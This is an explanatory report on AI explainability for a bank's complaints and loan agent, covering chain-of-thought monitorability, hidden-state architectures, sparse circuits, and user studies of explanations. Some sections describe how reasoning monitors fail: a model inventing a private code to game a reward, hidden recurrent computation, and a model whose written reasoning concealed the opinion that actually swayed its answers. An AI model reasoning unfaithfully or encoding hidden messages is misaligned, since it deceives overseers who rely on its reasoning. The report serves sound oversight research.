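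Korbak and colleagues warn about this loss but don't reject all grading of reasoning, because it might teach a model to reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They also list ways training can affect the reasoning indirectly. Largely the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers people like may change its reasoning too. Raters who see the reasoning may also prefer answers whose reasoning looks good.

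The laboratories have mostly chosen not to train on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

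Companies have a strong reason to reward brevity because they pay for every token, but doing so can also make a model's written reasoning less legible or less complete. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, and had another model grade legibility and coverage. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 out of 4 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and 3.480 after 200.

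They then tried to repair the model with a further round of training, which rewards reasoning that carries information about the answer. For each question, the program samples several pairs of reasoning and answer. It compares how likely an answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the sampled reasoning:

reward = [log P(answer | question, own reasoning) − log (average P(answer | question, each sampled reasoning))] ÷ answer length

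Suppose the agent answers with the single token "reject". This token has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that preceded it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other samples of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four samples were empty phrases such as "let me consider this carefully", the probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

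A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase comes to mean "reject". The training discourages this by penalising the model for changing which answers follow from a given text. It also concentrates on the least informative samples, so the model can't earn a higher reward by improving reasoning that is already clear. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular one.

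| Test set | Readability loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, recovering 56.3 percent of the loss brings the score back to about 3.66. If the shortening had cut the typical reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500, keeping 80.2 percent of that reduction would mean using about 600 tokens. This trade-off is good on science questions but much worse on mathematics.

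The extra training can also change what the model does. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but writes down more, from replacement, where it shifts to different reasoning and a different answer. Their method does not favor either, so a company that applies it to a finished product also has to repeat its ordinary tests.

### Reasoning in words or in hidden states

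A designer can also let the model do more of its work in numbers that nobody can read. In one proposed design, the model feeds its final layer's numbers straight back into the first layer without turning them into words. The argument for readable reasoning depends on the model having to put its intermediate steps into words, and this design removes that requirement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring how far a design allows this by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations between two readable points, such as one token and the next. Calculations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, because a computer can add them in pairs.

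Take a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function: 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers at once (1), adds them (2) and applies the function (1): 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies four numbers (1) and adds them (2): 3 steps.

The depth is at most 9. It is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result, but finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the method gives an upper limit.

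For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 steps at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length adds 20 steps, so a longer text doesn't let an ordinary transformer do much more hidden work. Other designs behave differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of values each layer handles per token, and *H* the number of hidden reasoning steps.

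| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which carries hidden values from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Chain of thought in hidden numbers | *H* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit |

As a rough guide, a model of Gemma's size that took 1,000 hidden reasoning steps could have a depth of nearly 12 million. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be able to grow without adding much depth. The automated calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

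The measure describes how much depth a design permits, but a model may use much less. It also depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that deciding this takes judgement. If a model's chain of thought has turned into gibberish, counting each token as readable greatly understates the depth.

The choice became a public dispute in September 2026, when news came out that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in GPT-6 Astra. The model runs a block of layers several times before it writes the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that studies of looped models found equal performance with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and promised more details.

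Some of the alarm seems overstated. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that looping doesn't suppress visible reasoning by itself. It adds hidden calculation before each token, as does making a model larger. Running a third of a model's layers four times instead of once roughly doubles its depth, far less than 1,000 hidden reasoning steps would add. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum analysis, also describes the hidden depth as bounded but calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning.

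Another forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, objects that limiting a looped model's loops per token may not limit its hidden reasoning over a whole answer. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. If early passes can read what later passes stored, information can travel from higher layers back to lower ones without going through the text. Whether this applies to Astra depends on details of its memory.

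Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. A bank could ask its supplier for the same figure. An engineer can calculate it before training starts, which is not possible with a standard like "sufficiently transparent".

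### What happened to Astra's reasoning text

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the December 2025 tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.

Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. In a few tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. One of these tests used health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. A complaints handler would face the same problem if the agent deferred to an officer's note and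 wrote a separate argument for the result.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, so leaving the text ungraded wasn't enough to keep it informative. This is probably partly because Astra relies less on the text. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and Sol on mathematics without written reasoning, and estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

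Pachocki adds two causes. Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other models, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so supervised output and unsupervised reasoning are becoming harder to separate. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects safety restrictions better than Sol. Korbak and colleagues had recommended that developers publish monitorability results and weigh them in release decisions, perhaps returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less readable during training. OpenAI did publish the results, and it says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability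 a core goal but says that auditing methods beyond the chain of thought are also needed.

The most useful finding for the bank is that the gap narrows when the reasoning is longer. The bank can have the model reason longer about complaints that could change a loan decision and more briefly about requests for a copy of a statement. It should also test the result on its own files. It could add a misleading note from an officer to 100 old complaints, find the cases where the note changes the recommendation, and count how often a handler who reads the chain of thought notices the note's influence.

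### Raw text for overseers, summaries for users

The people who oversee a model want to see its unedited reasoning, but if the bank showed that text to the applicant, she might reasonably take every line as the bank's view. A raw chain of thought might contain a wrong guess about her honesty, personal data from another file, or an argument the model later dropped.

Once customers can read a model's reasoning, the company has legal and reputational reasons to clean it up, and the easiest way is to train the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that users who saw the reasoning could spot and report problems, but fear that the pressure to clean it up would make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it to users.

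OpenAI hid the raw reasoning when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to Pachocki, the main purpose was to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning, and a secondary one was to stop competitors from training models on it. The second reason serves OpenAI's commercial interests, so outsiders may wonder how much each reason mattered.

A company that hides a model's reasoning text can offer users a summary of it. The summary is a post-hoc explanation, so it can leave out a doubtful step or make a tentative argument sound firm. It can also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's API, which customers' software uses to call the model, failed to supply up to 80 percent of the summaries on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

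Hiding the raw text also limits outside checks. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, could compare how often Astra and an older model mentioned being tested, but it couldn't do the same for Astra and Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Similarly, if a bank rents a model and receives only summaries, its handler can't tell whether a bad recommendation came from bad reasoning or a bad summary.

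The bank can keep the raw chain of thought in the restricted layer it already needs for authorities and courts, and require the supplier to provide it there. The bank can then write the applicant a separate letter from the recorded facts and check it against them. This gives the applicant an explanation meant for her and removes any reason to train the chain of thought to sound like a letter.

### Weight-sparse transformers

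Even a clear chain of thought does not explain the calculations behind each token. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make those calculations traceable by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of a network affects another, and in an ordinary, or dense, network nearly all of them are nonzero.

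Training starts with a dense network. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, and it gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron that could have had 2,000 connections keeps about two. With so few connections, the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

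The researchers then looked for circuits, the small groups of parts that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Extracting a circuit works like this:

1. The program gives each part of the network a switch.
2. When it switches a part off, it freezes that part's output at its average value over the training data, so the part no longer responds to the input.
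3. It adjusts the switches to keep errors on the task low while leaving on as few parts as possible.
4. The researchers check the result both ways. The remaining circuit must do the task by itself, and the full network must do badly without it.

The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. A later layer finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.

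A circuit like this lets a reader predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. In another task, the model must close nested lists with the right number of brackets. The researchers found that it estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The average should therefore become too weak in a very long list, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A chain of thought would not have revealed this error, because it lies in how the model calculates a single token.

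*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. Circuits for more complex tasks were less tidy, with some concepts still spread over several parts.

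They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This could eventually bring the method to models that people use. But the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation, and someone would have to test whether it is faithful to the dense model.

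### Routing output through named concepts

A designer who doesn't need a full circuit can make the model pass its information through concepts that people have named in advance. For the complaints agent, these might include "disputes a date" and "reports financial hardship". The network gives each concept a score, and a simple final layer turns the scores into a decision. If a letter plainly disputes a date but "disputes a date" scores near zero, the handler can see the error, correct the score and check whether the decision changes.

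*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to both classifying and generating text. The classifiers were competitive with black-box models. Generation is harder because a short list of concepts can't hold everything needed to choose the next word, so the researchers added unnamed neurons beside the named ones and trained the unnamed ones not to carry information about the named concepts. They built the generator on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, far larger than any weight-sparse model.

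The unnamed neurons limit what a reader can conclude. The score for "reports financial hardship" may be accurate while unnamed neurons determine the wording of the reply. A score can also measure more than its label describes. If most of the training letters about hardship came from one region, the score might partly measure the region. The design suits the bank better for sorting complaints than for drafting replies.

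### Localised architectures

Graphics processors exchange large amounts of data very quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical. Seet and colleagues argue that if communication between parts were slow and limited, designers would have to build models that keep each calculation in one place. Each part would have to do more by itself to make up for the lost connections, and training would penalise calculations that combine many inputs unless they improved the predictions enough.

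They draw an analogy with additive models and decision trees, which also avoid entangling many inputs. They cite a training method that made small networks more modular, with only a slight loss of performance, by penalising long connections between neurons. Lower energy use could give companies a commercial reason to switch.

The proposal consists of an argument and a survey of hardware, with no experiments. Analogue electronics already exist, but Seet and colleagues expect each part to do too little to change how models are built. In theory, molecular machines that calculate by changing shape are the best option for energy use and for how much each part can do, but there is currently no practical way to manufacture them.

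Slow connections also wouldn't guarantee readable parts. Seet and colleagues concede that the brain, their main example of a capable localised system, is hard to interpret. A part powerful enough to replace thousands of simple neurons could itself be a small black box. They suggest limiting parts to functions that people can interpret, but nobody knows how capable the system would remain under that limit.

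### Choosing between readable reasoning and traceable internals

| Design | What a reader can establish | Cost | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative chain of thought | Many of the steps and considerations the model used, but not that the list is complete | Longer reasoning, and giving up some savings from brevity or hidden states | Leading commercial models |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Which parts carry out a simple task, and that the model fails without them | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for comparable ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
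| Named concepts | How strongly each named concept affected the output | Choosing and labelling concepts, with unnamed neurons for free text | Eight billion parameters |
| Localised architecture | Unknown | New hardware for the full proposal | No working system at scale |

If an ordinary model handles a complaint for 1 cent, a weight-sparse model of comparable ability would cost 1 to 10 euros, if anyone could build one. Some banks might pay that for loan decisions, but no such model exists, so the bank can't buy traceable internals for its agent. Readable reasoning is available now and much cheaper, but it provides weaker evidence, which may weaken further as models need to write out less of their reasoning.

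The bank can depend less on either by having the language model extract facts from the letter and quote the sentence each one comes from: "Disputes the March payment. Source: 'Your branch posted it late.'" Ordinary software then looks up the posting date, and a written rule or an interpretable model determines what follows from it. The handler can check each extracted fact against the letter in a few seconds, without trusting the model's account of how it found them. The model may still miss something, so she should also read the letter.

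## Testing whether explanations help people

A complaints handler who sees each extracted fact beside the sentence it came from can check it in seconds. To find out whether she does so at the end of a long shift, the bank has to watch people use the screen. Even an explanation that is faithful, stable from one run to the next and quick to compute can lead its readers to worse decisions.

An acceptance test, which a customer runs before accepting delivery of a product, should measure whether an explanation's readers can predict what the system will do, notice its errors, rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The test should measure noticing and overruling separately. A loan officer may see that an income figure looks odd and still accept the recommendation, because overruling it means writing a page of reasons.

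### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and reviewers see its recommendation before they decide:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer follows it | 81 | 84 |
| AI right, reviewer spoils the answer | 4 | 1 |
| AI wrong, reviewer corrects it | 6 | 4 |
| AI wrong, reviewer follows it | 9 | 11 |
| **Correct at the end** | 87 | 88 |

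With explanations, one more answer ends up correct, so the product meets a requirement to improve accuracy. But reviewers correct only 4 of the AI's 15 errors with explanations, compared with 6 without them, so the product fails a requirement to help people oversee the AI.

The bank's choice between these requirements should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. With explanations, people spoil three fewer right answers but miss two more errors. If an uncaught error costs more than one and a half times as much as a spoiled right answer, the explanations do more harm than good, even though they raise accuracy.

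The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. Reviewers follow the AI in 95 cases with explanations and 90 without, which helps when the AI is usually right. If it were right in only 60 of 100 cases and reviewers kept the same habits, about 73 answers would be correct without explanations and 70 with them. Explanations would make no difference to the number of correct answers if the AI were right about 79 percent of the time. If a lender's model gets worse in a recession, an explanation that passed its test could start to reduce reviewers' accuracy.

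Asking the reviewers would probably not reveal any of this. They don't know which 11 errors they let through, and they may well feel more comfortable when they see explanations, because they then disagree with the AI half as often.

### Simple models and unusual apartments

Many designers assume that people supervise a model better when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could account for differences in behaviour.

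People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because its formula added a large sum for each bathroom (350,000 dollars at New York prices). In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box.

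Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, people who saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and again the formula made no significant difference.

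The participants were laypeople who used one simple model for a short time, and loan officers who use the same model for years may learn where it fails. Still, a warning that a file is unusual may help an officer more than the model's curves do. Seeing how the model works may be more useful to an inspector who has time to look for faults. The researchers could design the misleading apartments because they had read the formula and seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

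The first experiment also showed that stated confidence can be a poor guide to behaviour. People reported more confidence in the two-input formula than in the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Several earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in nearly all of these studies, the AI would have done better alone. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test.

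On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 percent right and the AI got 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence got 89 percent. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, people got 88 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

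On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved performance by 5 percent in cases where the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of those mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught people to rely on the AI less. The effect of an explanation therefore depends partly on the kind of errors the AI makes.

People rated some explanations as useful even though the explanations did not measurably improve their decisions. In one version, a researcher wrote the explanations by hand, and they also covered the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. On the law questions, the figures were 63 and 45 percent. Accuracy did not improve significantly on either task, so a company that relied on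 a satisfaction survey would have approved a feature that did not measurably help people decide.

The comparison group matters too. If the bank compared officers who had recommendations and explanations with officers who had neither, it would credit the explanations with the benefit of the recommendations.

### What the 2026 studies add

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed studies of whether people can tell good AI advice from bad and act accordingly. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An officer may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it mainly because it agrees with her.

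Only 22 of the review's 729 search results met its criteria. The review excluded several studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer. Interventions meant to improve reliance on AI helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, so the review is weak evidence about experienced loan officers.

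Fluent explanations from language models do not seem to have solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

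The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. An exploratory analysis linked much of the increase across the explanation groups to cases where the AI was wrong. About 30 percent of people shown a bare prediction or a neutral explanation outperformed the AI, compared with 23 percent in the two groups shown persuasive explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

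GPT-4o is far behind today's models, and on these tasks it was right only about 67 to 76 percent of the time. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect people to react very differently to the newer ones, though they haven't tested this. Following a more accurate AI would more often be right, but reviewers would see fewer errors and might get worse at spotting them.

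A November 2026 experiment produced a pattern much like the 100-case example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was right. Since the AI was right in 75 percent of cases, more agreement led to more correct answers.

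Some people also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two matched, people followed the AI more, although it was no more accurate in those cases. When the assessments conflicted, people's decisions did not change. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

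These studies mostly confirm the earlier results, but Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations did improve decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. A bank could therefore show the officer the payslip behind an income figure.

### Nine infants at a Norwegian hospital

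Clinicians at St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim wanted something they could verify. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants. The researchers observed the clinicians for 73 hours, attended ten of the developers' meetings and held eight interviews with the development team. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each estimate only after they had decided on further treatment.

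The developers began by asking the clinicians what explanations they needed, but the clinicians couldn't say. The developers then showed them the AI's estimate with no explanation and waited for questions. The estimate for the first infant was 1 percent, and the clinicians agreed and had little to ask. The estimate for the second was also 1 percent, but this time the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. One asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

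The developers also watched one clinician settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until her two colleagues saw the sign she had noticed. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video. With the third infant, the clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the estimated risk was highest. They noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

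The hardest case was the eighth infant. The AI estimated a 76 percent risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further assessment. The infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

The clinicians evaluated the AI much as they would a colleague's opinion, by going back to the video and judging for themselves, though the developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP. Sporsem and colleagues call for "evaluative requirements", which specify how a system must let users compare its output with their own assessment.

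The graph shows when the estimated risk rises, but not why. The clinicians themselves attributed the rise to the clenched fist, but the model may have reacted to something else in those seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the AI reasons as they do and give its output too much weight. When that output conflicts with their own judgment, they may doubt themselves first.

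The study is good evidence about how to find out what users need, but it did not measure whether the graph improved decisions. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would include about one with the condition. Two authors were also informants, and the hospital may profit from the system.

### When a fluent explanation is wrong

A language model can turn a list of factors into an explanation suited to the reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "Explanatory AI". It is meant to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?"

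The researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, interviewed six AI experts, and combined the results with theories of explanation. They derived five requirements and split each into two design principles:

- **Purpose:** support both urgent decisions and learning, and reason in terms of the user's work.
- **Communication:** tell a coherent story, and answer follow-up questions.
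- **Plausibility:** ground explanations in professional knowledge, and check them more strictly when mistakes could do more harm.
- **Adaptation:** adjust to the reader's skill and language, and offer formats such as speech and video.
- **Mental effort:** show the essentials first, and filter out less relevant detail.

The nurses wanted advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague, and some stopped reading long texts after the first sentence. These are useful findings about what people want, but Meske and colleagues did not build a working system or test their five mock-ups on users. They say they have no evidence of better understanding, decisions or safety.

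They also observed that some nurses felt more confident after a short, confident explanation, even when they did not fully understand the system's logic. Meske and colleagues cite research in which verbal explanations increased reliance, and combining them with numerical ones increased blind trust. An explanation that follows the principles on communication and mental effort could therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

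To deal with this, they distinguish five qualities of a good explanation. Suppose the bank's model raised an applicant's estimated risk mainly because her job start date was recent, but a clerk had mistyped the date. A language model writes this explanation for the loan officer: "Her debt payments take up 31 percent of her income, which leaves little room for unexpected costs."

| Quality | Question | Result |
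|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the officer? | Yes |
| Truthfulness | Are the facts correct? | Yes, the payments do take up 31 percent |
| Domain validity | Does it fit accepted lending practice? | Yes |
| Fidelity | Did this drive the estimate? | No, the start date did |
| Actionability | Does it support a sound decision? | No, the officer checks the debts and misses the wrong date |

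The officer can judge the first three from the text, the file and her own experience, but she can't judge fidelity without information from the model. A sentence that does well on the first three also gives her less reason to look further.

Meske and colleagues would let a system leave out minor details, but would not let it give reasons that the underlying model does not support. When the system can't verify an explanation, they would normally have it withhold the text or mark it as unverified. This is a sensible rule, but they did not measure how often language models would break it.

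The bank can measure how well the explanations match the attributions before any officer reads them. It could have the language model explain 200 past decisions and count how often the text mentions a factor that is not among the leading attributions. It could then swap the top two factors in the list it gives the language model. If debt was the top factor and the text still gives it as the main reason after the swap, the language model is probably writing from its general knowledge of lending. These checks compare the text only with the attributions, so the bank must test separately whether the attributions are faithful to the scoring model.

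### A test plan for the loan officer's screen

The bank's draft contract requires officers to catch eight of ten planted data errors in 20 files. An officer who objected to every file would pass, so the test also has to count the right recommendations that officers reject. A fuller trial could run like this:

1. **Set the pass marks.** The bank decides what an uncaught error and a spoiled right answer cost before it sees any results.
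2. **Check the explanations against the model.** If they are unfaithful, the supplier fixes them before the trial.
3. **Choose 50 files.** In 15 of them the recommendation is wrong, for example because of a planted data error that reverses the result once someone corrects it. Senior officers agree on the right answer for every file in advance.
4. **Divide the officers at random.** One group sees the estimate and any warnings. The other sees the same screen with explanations. Both groups get the same files and the same time.
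5. **Record what they do.** For each file, the software stores the decision, the time taken and any fault the officer names.
6. **Ask for predictions.** Officers then guess the system's estimates for ten new files.

The pass marks here are illustrative:

| Ability | Pass mark for the group with explanations |
|---|---|
| Predict the system | A smaller average miss than the other group |
| Notice errors | Name the fault in at least 9 of the 15 files |
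| Overrule it when it is wrong | Overrule at least 8 of the 15, with no significant fall compared with the other group |
| Rely on it when it is right | Overrule no more than 2 of the other 35 |

Officers will meet errors in 30 percent of the files, which may make them more suspicious than usual. The bank also has to convert the results to the error rate it expects in practice. For an AI that is right in 85 of 100 cases:

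correct answers per 100 = 85 × (1 − share of right answers spoiled) + 15 × share of errors corrected

The bank needs about 195 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in corrected errors from 40 to 27 percent, as in the 100-case example. Thirteen officers per group would be enough if every judgement were independent. But careful officers will tend to catch more errors than hurried ones, so judgements by the same officer are related, and about 22 officers per group is safer. At three minutes a file, the main task would take all 44 officers a combined 110 hours. Even with this trial, the bank could easily miss a fall from 40 to 35 percent, which would take nearly 1,500 such judgements in each group to detect reliably.

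The trial should show information in the same order as the finished product. A smaller group could decide alone, then see the recommendation, and then the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes such a staged design, which separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. The third apartment experiment suggests that deciding first can change how people use the advice, so the bank should analyse this group separately.

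The bank can still ask officers whether they like the screen, since they may ignore a feature they find annoying. But it should not use their ratings to decide whether the screen passes the test.

If officers with explanations catch fewer errors, the bank could warn them about unusual files, ask them to decide before they see the estimate, or link each reason to the document it is based on. It would then have to repeat the trial with new files. It could also remove the explanation from the officer's screen, but it would still have to give the refused applicant the reasons for the decision.

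## What is known about the effect of requirements on design

To show that a requirement changed a design, a researcher has to establish what the designers would have built without it. If a bank replaces a neural network with a scorecard soon after a new law, the law may be the reason, but the bank's loan officers may also have disliked the network, or the scorecard may have been cheaper to maintain. Interviews are the weakest evidence because they rely on the designers' own answers. In a simulation, researchers infer the answer from real data and a set of assumptions. The strongest evidence would come from comparing real designs before and after a rule took effect, both at firms that had to follow it and at firms that did not.

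### What practitioners report

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly in Europe. They came from banks, software vendors, consultancies and an electronic money company. Each ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed by importance and then explained the order. The researchers used the rankings to start a conversation and did not analyse them statistically.

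The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet first. When demands conflicted, they held those two fixed and adjusted the rest. Some kept a complex model and changed the explanation around it. One interviewee used a language model to turn Shapley values into plainer text, and another scaled the detail of the audit trail to how much the system could do by itself. In such cases the requirement adds a component without changing the model.

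Two project managers at the same bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes, such as neural networks, to make decisions. Evite and colleagues report this claim without checking it against the supervisors' rules. Even if the managers are wrong, their belief may have kept the bank from building such models, and a researcher who compared only the texts of laws would miss that effect. The paper also cites earlier research in which organisations worried that a more complex model would take longer to approve, which might be enough to make a team with a tight deadline choose a scorecard.

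A developer at a bank in Asia said his team made the opposite choice and built a black-box credit model that used data such as app logins and cash machine withdrawals. The bank's credit card base grew by 40 percent. A vendor in the region said that regulators there rarely asked how a model worked. The bank also had different customers and data, so light regulation may not be what allowed the black box. Some demand for explanations would evidently exist without any regulator. The developer still had to explain the model to his business colleagues, who were used to regression coefficients and could not follow the SHAP charts, so he translated the charts into words by hand.

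*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) gives the clearest account of a requirement changing the model itself. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's voluntary AI principles. One said that the team had sometimes chosen an explainable model over one that performed slightly better, because the better model's reasoning would have been harder to convey. The same person recalled that at a first meeting, nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted, but people wanted to see the risk profiles behind the score. This suggests that the system's intended users influenced the choice. It is much weaker evidence that the government's principles did, especially since the interviewers had sent all participants a summary of those principles beforehand.

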